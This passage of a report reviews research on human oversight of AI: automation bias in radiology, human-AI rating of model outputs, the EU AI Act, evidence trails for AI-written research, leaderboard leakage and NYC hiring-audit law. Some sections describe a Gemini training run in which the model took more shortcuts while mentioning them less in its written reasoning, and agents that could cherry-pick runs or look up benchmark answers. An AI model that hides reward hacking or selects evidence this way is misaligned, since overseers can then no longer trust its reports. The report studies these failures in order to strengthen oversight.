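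It is harder to say whether the radiologists caught the cancers the AI had missed. They found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7. There may have been very few to find, or the low scores may have made the radiologists less watchful. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the software gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers, though many of the rest may not have been visible on the scan.

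### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Researchers can answer this question more directly in laboratory experiments, because they know in advance which suggestions are wrong. The best-known experiment is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

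When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones chose correctly in 19.8% of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8% and the very experienced in 45.5%. This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the figures only compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the twelve scans the radiologists would have judged correctly without the AI.

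A later British experiment does make that comparison, using the real errors of a commercial product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues describe how ten readers from the national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The team published full results in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these scans slightly less intently, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

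However, on 14 normal scans where the AI had marked something suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie shows one normal scan that six of the ten readers wanted to follow up when they read it alone. With the AI, which put three marks on the scan with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, only two did. The low scores may have reassured them.

False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 after the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Experience seems to protect readers against false alarms better than against misses.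 This makes sense, because an expert can examine and dismiss a spot the AI has wrongly flagged, but has no flagged spot to examine when the AI misses an aneurysm.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation in Milan in which six breast radiologists reviewed 200 examinations under three conditions. They followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to the same outlet's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

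### How both results can hold

The experiments contain far more AI errors than a radiologist meets at work. In the British test set, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Suppose AI support costs readers 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers that the AI misses, as it did there, and gains them g points on the cancers that the AI finds. If the AI misses a share m of all cancers, the readers break even when

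g = 32m / (1 − m)

If the AI misses 35% of cancers (m = 0.35), as in the experiment, the gain g has to be about 17 points. If it misses 10%, 3.6 points is enough. Radiologists in a trial can therefore find more cancers with AI support even if they rely on the AI too much whenever it fails to mark a cancer.

Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final MASAI paper, told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that the risk of erroneous AI information is relatively low because AI can match radiologists at reading mammograms. But rare errors may also be harder to catch. A radiologist who has seen thousands of correct low scores has little reason to doubt the next one, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow over time. Experiments that last a session or two can't measure whether it does.

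The timing of the advice also matters. In MASAI, radiologists searched each scan once before they saw the AI's marks, but they already knew the risk score. Lång and colleagues expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and a high score to make them look harder, and designed the trial to use this bias. MASAI therefore shows that the AI's influence did more good than harm in this workflow, with experienced readers and one AI system. It doesn't show that radiologists resist that influence.

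Other arrangements keep the human judgment independent of the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists from relaxing when the AI finds nothing, but they still have to do all the initial readings.

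The AI can also read first and a person second. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this on scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each scan, it was randomly decided whether they saw annotations from the AI or from another radiologist, and whether they knew which. Given equally good first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI, mostly because the second readers rejected its false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew who had read first.

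Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% when a human did, because the AI raised too many false alarms for the second readers to remove them all. Across all 1,760 double readings, whether a human or the AI read first, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also introduced 68 errors, including 13 cases in which they dismissed a cancer that the first reader had found.

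### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Radiologists train for years, but many people who check AI outputs are paid online workers. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked such workers to decide whether single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The test set contained 1,918 sentences with reference labels from high-quality raters.

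The researchers also built an AI rater that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

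On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers picked 0.62 from the thresholds that worked best on this same data, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

They then tested whether the AI could help raters with the hard sentences. Separate groups of raters worked alone or with one of nine versions of the AI's output. With no help, individual raters were right on 69.3% of the 280 sentences. Only one version clearly improved on that, by showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict. Those raters were right on 73.3%.

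Dividing the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right shows why. With quotations alone, raters improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no worse where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where it was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor hurt, and they may have ignored the arguments.

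These results cast doubt on some popular remedies. Thomas Dratsch suggested to RSNA that AI systems could show the probability of each output, that users could learn how the system reasons, and that they should feel accountable for their decisions. Jain and colleagues tried versions of the first two. Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its confidence or reasoning relied on it too much, even though they had read several warnings that the AI's information could be misleading. But the raters were not radiologists, and the experiment did not test longer training or accountability.

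When several raters judged each hard sentence with the help of quotations, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Part of this gain may have come from practice. In a later round, unaided individuals from the same pool were right on 82.7% of the full test set, up from 75.1%. Sending them the uncertain sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. Quotations no longer helped these practised raters, and seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A company that tests its reviewing process only once could miss such a change.

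Sending people only the cases the AI is unsure about also means that no one reviews its confident mistakes. In the arrangement that reached 91.3%, about 167 sentences still had the wrong verdict, and no person had looked at roughly 125 of those because the AI was confident about them. Finding these mistakes would require random spot checks like those election auditors use.

### Newer models and harder questions

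Two experiments from 2026 show that these gains do not carry over easily to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority human answer on 49.9%. Using confidence to decide which questions to send to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%. The gain was small because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

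The researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Nearly all the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, the gain was not statistically significant.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of tasks that resemble overseeing AI, such as spotting lies or unsafe plans. It covered 3,957 items, 416 raters and models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini families. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Majorities of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but not always the same ones. A perfect method of choosing between their answers would be right on 78.0%.

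Kohli's study of nine AI judges left open whether mixed panels are more independent. Here, the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. By Kohli's formula, a human majority and a model count as about 1.42 independent votes, and the two models count as 1.25. So people add information that a second model does not, but the difference is modest.

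Most of that advantage disappeared once people had help from the AI. One group saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, without confidence scores. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Another group worked through a series of smaller questions, many of which Gemini had already answered. Their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would have missed the decline in both groups.

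Listing alternatives did not help the raters either. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, the raters seldom chose the right one. On a lie-detection test, they did so in 11% of the cases where they picked an answer from the list. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of these results, but the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found when they showed raters a verdict.

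Shi and colleagues also tested rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources. The methods did not reliably identify which answers were wrong. DeepMind's AI rater worked on a single type of task, where its confidence measure was fairly well calibrated, which probably explains much of its success.

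### Article 14 and the case against it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a form of double reading.

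The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to mammography software.

The experiments suggest that awareness will not be enough, because repeated warnings did little for DeepMind's raters. Article 14 does not set the share of the AI's errors that overseers should catch, or require anyone to measure the share they do catch. A provider could meet the wording by supplying a good manual and an override button, even if reviewers hardly ever use the button when they should.

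The legal scholar Ben Green has argued that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors to the person who approved the output. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before the system is used.

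One reply is that poor oversight often comes from a poor workflow, which people can test and improve. MASAI comes close to the kind of experiment Green asks for. Its protocol set in advance how many extra interval cancers would be acceptable, and the researchers could have halted the trial if detection with AI support had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. DeepMind's raters did better when they saw the evidence without the verdict. Shi and colleagues recommend testing a workflow in which reviewers commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's.

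To find out whether its reviewers catch the AI's errors, an organisation would have to measure their accuracy separately on the cases the AI gets wrong. This is difficult when errors are rare. In MASAI's safety data, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 scans with a low risk score, so a random sample would contain hardly any. A hospital could mix old scans of cancers that the AI missed into the daily work, although radiologists who know about such tests may be more careful than usual.

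Better workflows and measurement address Green's doubts about human ability more fully than they address the objection that oversight can legitimise a system nobody should use. They also depend on someone eventually finding out whether the person or the software was right. A cancer that a radiologist missed usually appears in a cancer registry within a few years. By contrast, an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it cannot count how often the reviewer should have overruled the software.

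## Evidence trails for AI-written research and agent leaderboards

AI systems now produce whole research reports, including the code, experiments and citations. No registry records their wrong conclusions the way cancer registries record missed tumours, and other people may build on a wrong conclusion for years before anyone notices. Checking a report sooner requires a trail of the evidence behind it, and several teams have recently built or proposed formats for one.

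### From a sentence to a log line

To make an AI agent's report on its own experiment checkable, a program or a person splits the text into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. Each claim is then linked to whatever should support it, such as a passage in a cited paper, a line in a log or a test result.

The trail also stores the version of every file, usually with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters one character. It records who or what checked each link, the rule used and the result.

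Someone can assemble this evidence after the report is finished, or the agent's software can record it during the work. Recording it during the work takes less effort and loses less information. But the system being audited then produces much of the evidence that others will use to audit it, and it may learn to produce whatever satisfies the checkers.

### A graph for one number

Qian and Ge propose a common format for such trails, the "verification graph", in *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026). It has six parts:

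A = (C, E, L, D, P, M)

Their example, with invented numbers, is a report that a new method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test, compared with 52.3 for an older method, and so improved the score by 5.8 points. A small graph for this improvement could look like this:

| Part | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| C, claims | c₁: the new method scores 58.1. c₂: the old method scores 52.3. c₃: the improvement is 5.8 points. |
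| E, evidence | e₁: log line "0.581". e₂: log line "0.523". e₃: settings file, new method ran on "test". e₄: settings file, old method ran on "test_v1". |
| L, links from evidence to claims | e₁ supports c₁. e₂ supports c₂. e₃ and e₄ together contradict c₃. |
| D, dependencies between claims | c₃ compares c₁ with c₂. |
| P, provenance | Code versions, random seeds and commands for both runs. |
| M, cost of checking | Comparing the files: about three seconds. Repeating the experiment: about 40 minutes on a graphics processor. |

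Both scores are accurate. The mistake is in c₃, because the two methods were run on different versions of the test. A reviewer who had only the prose would probably rerun the new method, get 58.1 again and feel reassured. With the graph, the reviewer can compare e₃ with e₄ before rerunning anything.

Since nobody can check everything, Qian and Ge treat the audit as a budgeting problem. A plan π decides which checks to run on which claims, and the best plan is the one that solves

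maximise E[success(π)], subject to cost(π) ≤ B

The auditor succeeds by finding a serious flaw or correctly passing a sound report. The budget B sets separate limits for making the report checkable, running the checks and finding out how far to trust them. The auditor must also declare in advance what counts as evidence and how much risk is acceptable. Two auditors who reach different verdicts can then tell whether they disagree about the facts or only about the rules.

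The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiment, so it is still unknown whether reviewers with a graph find more flaws than reviewers without one. Qian and Ge suggest testing this on a mix of reports with planted flaws, reports with natural flaws and sound reports.

Published research sometimes contains comparisons that look valid but aren't. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want a system that traces each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on. They also want a public platform for failed replications, criticisms and small corrections, which researchers now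 tend to leave in chat servers and social media threads where few others will find them.

### What CrossAudit's code and its model caught

In CrossAudit, the auditing system described in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, one AI model writes code or a report, and a model from a different company audits it. The principle is that "the model names its evidence, and code verifies it". In scientific work, the writing model has to annotate every number in a report with the file and the exact text it came from. A program then looks up that text and compares it with the number.

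If a code check fails, the program blocks the work regardless of the auditing model's judgment. If only the auditing model flags a problem, the program blocks the work or sends it to a person, depending on the project's settings. Work that passes gets a receipt, which ties the verdict to one version of the files, one version of the auditing rules and a fingerprint of all the findings. An outsider can recompute the fingerprint and rerun the code checks. The auditing model's judgments are less repeatable, since it may give a different answer when rerun.

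To test the system on reported results, the researcher took 74 correct scientific calculations and made one sound report and one faulty report from each. For 49 of the faulty reports, the files were inconsistent with one another. For the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in the log, the results file and the report. A separate test used 280 small data tables, half of which had an inserted fault such as mixed units or duplicated rows.

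| | Flagged by code | Flagged by the auditing model |
|---|---|---|
| 49 inconsistent reports | 49 | not measured separately |
| 25 consistently wrong reports | 0 | 23 |
| 74 sound reports | 0 | 12 |
| 140 faulty data tables | 92 | 65 |
| 140 sound data tables | 0 | 4 |

The code only tests whether the files agree, so it could not detect the consistently wrong reports. The auditing model usually found them by redoing the calculation, and in one case worked out that a value should be 1 where the report gave 1,000. However, two of its 23 flags were based on wrong arithmetic. Rerunning the programs and comparing the output with the reports missed only four faults in the whole set, all in values close to zero, so it is the safer test where a rerun is feasible.

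The researcher reviewed the 12 flags on sound reports and found that eight pointed to real defects in the test material, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. An auditor's false alarm rate can therefore partly reflect mistakes by whoever built the test.

On the data tables, the code and the auditing model together flagged 112 of the 140 faulty ones and both missed 28. If their misses had been statistically independent, the expected number would have been

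140 × (48/140) × (75/140) ≈ 26

So the two missed the same tables about as often as chance would predict, whereas Kohli's nine language models tended to fail on the same items. The model detected that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. But it missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, faults that can only be detected by comparing many rows. The misses may have been nearly independent partly because of the choice of faults, since there were seven kinds with 20 tables each.

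The auditing model's verdicts also depended on how the researcher described the task. On scientific code, it flagged 68.7% of correct programs when the description began with the whole research problem, partly because it objected that a single step did not solve the whole problem. After the researcher rewrote the description around the single step, the model flagged only 36.0% of correct programs, but it also caught fewer defective ones, down from 87.7% to 72.8%. An evidence trail that stores the verdict without the instructions would therefore omit much of what explains the verdict.

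These tests used small files and faults that were mostly inserted on purpose, and a single model wrote the code. AI models also did all the rating, and one of the raters was the agent that had designed the studies.

### Claims by AI scientists

An AI scientist is a system that carries out research on its own, from reading the literature to writing the paper. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited four of them, including their own, XCIENTIST, in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They asked whether cited sources supported the reasons for an idea, whether the code that ran implemented the method described in the system's paper, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions.

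In one XCIENTIST project, the agent was supposed to improve an existing traffic forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions. Its first program replaced the model instead and performed worse. If a report had presented that result as a test of added corrections, its conclusion could have been wrong even if every number was accurate. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the corrections.

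The audit labelled each link between a claim and its basis as supported, mismatched or unverifiable (not settled by the available records). A language model with web access then searched more widely for evidence on all 198 unverifiable records. The mismatch columns below are totals calculated from the paper's figures.

| System | Records | Unverifiable at first | Mismatched at first | Mismatched after the wider search |
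|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 26 (7.2%) | 3 (0.8%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 51 (41.8%) | 7 (5.7%) | 23 (18.9%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 56 (50.5%) | 1 (0.9%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 65 (58.6%) | 6 (5.4%) | 16 (14.4%) |

The first audit could not check half of EvoScientist's 111 records. It found one mismatch in the rest, which made EvoScientist seem about as accurate as XCIENTIST, but a wider search found eight more among the unchecked records. Across all four systems, the first audit found 17 mismatches and the wider search found another 35. A low count of proven errors is weak evidence of accuracy when a system keeps poor records. But the wider search also found support for 135 of the 198 records that the first audit could not verify, so it would have been wrong to treat every undocumented claim as false.

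People then reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 (70%) of the automated labels. In five of the other six, they recovered run records or results that the automated audit had lacked, and changed "unverifiable" to "supported". In the sixth, they withdrew a reported mismatch after clarifying what the claim attributed to its source. All six corrections favoured the AI scientists. The 70% doesn't measure how often people and the model agree on the same evidence, because the people could look for more evidence. Twenty hand-picked records are also too few to estimate an error rate.

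The larger weakness is that Wang and colleagues evaluated their own system. They designed XCIENTIST to keep the kinds of record the audit looked for, which gave it an advantage. The audit also used each system's own claims, which differed in number and content. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depended on which records were available, and they don't show which part of XCIENTIST caused the difference in results. An auditor with no stake in the result would still have to repeat the audit with equal access to all four systems' files.

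### Two coders and a leaderboard

Leaderboards rank AI agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A high score is evidence of skill only if the agent did not have the answers. The agent could have seen them in its training data or looked them up during the test, or the testing software could have put them in the agent's instructions by mistake.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined these three routes for nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The team rated each route as open, partly open, closed or unknown, and called it closed only if they had complete evidence that answers could not get through. A missing log counted as unknown. Under this strict rule, none of the 27 ratings was "closed". The team confirmed leaks through the testing software in four of the nine set-ups, one of them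 in an older version.

Two of the researchers first made 117 judgments independently and agreed on 90 of them, or 77%. They agreed much less often on whether a leak had happened and by which route, matching in only four of nine set-ups. One researcher then proposed how to settle the 27 disagreements, and the other accepted 26 of the proposals. The second researcher may have been right to accept them, but was no longer an independent check after seeing the proposed answers. The team kept both original sets of judgments, so a critic can see which labels were in dispute.

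Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches about 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which agents repair real software. Seven led directly to information from a task's official solution. An agent with web access could therefore have found that information, but Yang and colleagues distinguish this opportunity to cheat from actual cheating, which the searches don't show.

They also tested whether two models remembered the benchmark. Each model read a description of a bug and named up to three files that might need changing. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and for 61% of similar tasks from the same software projects. With 100 pairs of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −3 to +23 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both memory and no effect.

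Yang and colleagues also built an automatic scorer to detect when a model had reproduced part of the official solution. It flagged three of 168 answers. People who read a sample of the answers found five with copied material, only one of which the scorer had caught. Without the human check, an auditor could easily have reported that copying was rare, but the researchers left the question open.

### Errors in the answer key

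Even an agent that never saw the answers can get the wrong score if the answers are wrong. This can happen with SciCode, the source of CrossAudit's scientific programs and one of the four benchmark set-ups with a confirmed leak. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an independent expert audit of SciCode found tasks that contradicted themselves, official answers that nobody could reproduce, and tolerances so tight that they rejected correct solutions.

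Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, had similar problems. In July 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse reported that published research conflicted with the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The maintainers asked experts to review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They also started a version that they revise over time.

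OpenAI organised the selection of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks in 2024 and audited part of the benchmark in early 2026. It re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 59% of them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59% doesn't apply to the rest. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the whole set, enough to obscure the differences between leading models.

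Revising a benchmark keeps it useful, but scores from before and after a correction are not comparable. A leaderboard therefore needs to record which version of the questions each agent answered, and preferably the individual answers. If the answers are saved, someone can regrade them with the corrected key without rerunning the agent.

### How genuine records mislead

An evidence trail can mislead even when every document in it is genuine, because a cited paper may not support the claim. Wang and colleagues give the example of an AI scientist that cites a finding as general support for a design when the finding holds only under restricted conditions. Checking that the paper exists will not reveal this. The trail has to point to the relevant passage, including the conditions the finding depends on, and a person or a model has to compare that passage with the claim.

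A link can also stop working, or the page behind it can change. A checker who finds a dead link cannot tell whether the source supported the claim, and one who finds an altered page may blame the writer unfairly. Storing a copy of the passage with its date and hash when the agent reads it avoids both problems. XCIENTIST keeps such passages, and a stricter setting in CrossAudit allows a report to cite only sources that the writing model fetched through a monitored tool.

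Logs can mislead by omission. Suppose an agent tests a useless method 20 times with different random seeds, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" improvement by luck. The chance of at least one such result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If the agent keeps only the best run, that run's log will be authentic, its numbers will match the report and a rerun with the same seed will give the same result. CrossAudit's code checks would therefore pass the run. Software that the agent cannot edit would have to record every run, including the failures, to expose the selection.

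Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text like any other output, and training can change what it mentions, so auditors can't assume it is an accurate log of what the model did. Google, for example, describes one training run in which the scoring that shaped the model's behaviour also covered its written reasoning (*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa, 2026).

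Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

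If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, and those it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have seen about 10% fewer shortcuts even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run that did not score the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4. The written reasoning still revealed nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so it remained useful. But the absence of a mention is weak evidence that the model took no shortcut, and auditors should prefer records that other software makes of the model's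 actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed.

### Votes on a blockchain

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for auditing written reasoning without relying on a single trusted auditor. A language model breaks the reasoning into segments, from the overall goal down to single calculations. Each segment goes to several auditors, who may be programs, language models or people. They first submit a hash of their vote and reveal the vote later, so they can't copy each other. The system records the votes and outcomes on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers so that no one party can quietly rewrite it. It stores the reasoning separately and shows each auditor only some of the segments, which makes it harder to copy the model that produced the reasoning.

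In a test on 200 examples with known errors, TRUST judged 72.4% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes to simulate dishonest auditors, the figures were 63.4% and 61.4%, a difference within the reported variation. In another test, TRUST was right only 34.1% of the time. The best single model was right 60.9% of the time but was strongly biased towards its own reasoning. TRUST did better in a test with human auditors, but that test involved only 15 doctoral students and ten school-level mathematics problems.

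The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes that auditors err independently, which language models generally do not. If each auditor is wrong 30% of the time, the rate the paper uses for people, a majority vote of five independent auditors is wrong about 16% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is wrong less than 2% of the time. If all the auditors err on the same segments, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, however many auditors there are.

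The guarantee also states that dishonest auditors lose money, but it models them as always voting wrongly. A lazy auditor who approves everything would do much better. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning segments are correct. In their example, a correct vote earns 6 units and a wrong one costs 8 with a probability of at most 0.5. If 80% of segments are correct, the expected earnings per segment are at least

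honest auditor: 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

auditor who approves everything: 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4.0

The lazy auditor would earn more and build a better reputation, since reputation in TRUST depends on the share of correct votes. Huang and colleagues recognise this danger of rubber-stamping and suggest planting segments with known errors. On these numbers, honest work would pay better only if more than one segment in eight were a planted error, assuming honest auditors did no better on planted errors than on other segments.

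The blockchain can prove that an auditor voted a certain way at a certain time, which helps if someone later denies the vote or tries to remove an embarrassing one. But it would preserve a rubber-stamped approval as securely as a careful one, and it cannot show that the vote was right or that the model reasoned the way it wrote down.

Hiding most of the reasoning from each auditor also has a drawback. In Qian and Ge's example, one auditor could correctly approve the score of 58.1 and another the score of 52.3. Only an auditor who saw both settings files would notice that the two methods had been evaluated on different tests.

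## Outside auditors of hiring software and of AI developers

An auditor needs access to the evidence, and the organisation under audit usually decides who gets it. New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since 2023. Companies that develop the most capable AI models have mostly picked their own reviewers and negotiated the terms. Both arrangements have produced some useful audits but leave the audited company with a lot of control over what the auditor examines. In New York, employers can often decide whether an audit takes place.

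### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring or promotion by scoring, ranking or classifying people. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its guidance page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers and employment agencies may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

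The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The city's rule, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* summarises, requires these ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. It also requires them for combinations of these categories. Suppose a tool screens 800 applicants:

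| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.70 |

When applicants are grouped only by sex, the tool selects 30% of men and 25.5% of women, a ratio of 0.85. When they are grouped only by race, the ratio for Black applicants is also 0.85. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look, so both figures would seem acceptable. The tool's far lower selection rate for Black women appears only when applicants are grouped by both sex and race.

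Many tools give each person a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. This can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 160 of them are men, then 16% of men and 4% of women get an interview. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, which would not appear in the audit.

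The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the scores are relevant to the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well on it. The audit doesn't cover age or disability either.

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, and the rates and ratios. A reader can check the arithmetic but not the counts, because the applicants' records stay with the employer or the software's vendor.

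A poor result has no direct consequences under Local Law 144. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that the city's guidance says employers do not have to act on the result, so an employer could publish the ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. But other laws forbid discrimination, and an amendment to New York State's human rights law requires any practice with a discriminatory effect to serve a business necessity that no less discriminatory practice could meet. A published ratio of 0.70 might help a rejected applicant bring a case, which gives employers with poor results a reason to conclude that they didn't need an audit.

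### Employers who decide whether the law applies

The city made that conclusion easy to reach by defining "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. Under the definition that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2022) proposed and later adopted, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in some other way.

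Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants, and the employer's policy gives equal weight to the ranking, the CV and a recruiter's impression. No criterion outweighs the others, so the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply. If the recruiter opens only the 50 top-ranked CVs, the software has in effect rejected the other 950 people. But outsiders can't see this, and an employer who considers the tool exempt doesn't have to publish anything or notify anyone under this law.

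Few employers published audits. About ten weeks after enforcement began in July 2023, Fleischer-Black found public results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In the fullest early study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

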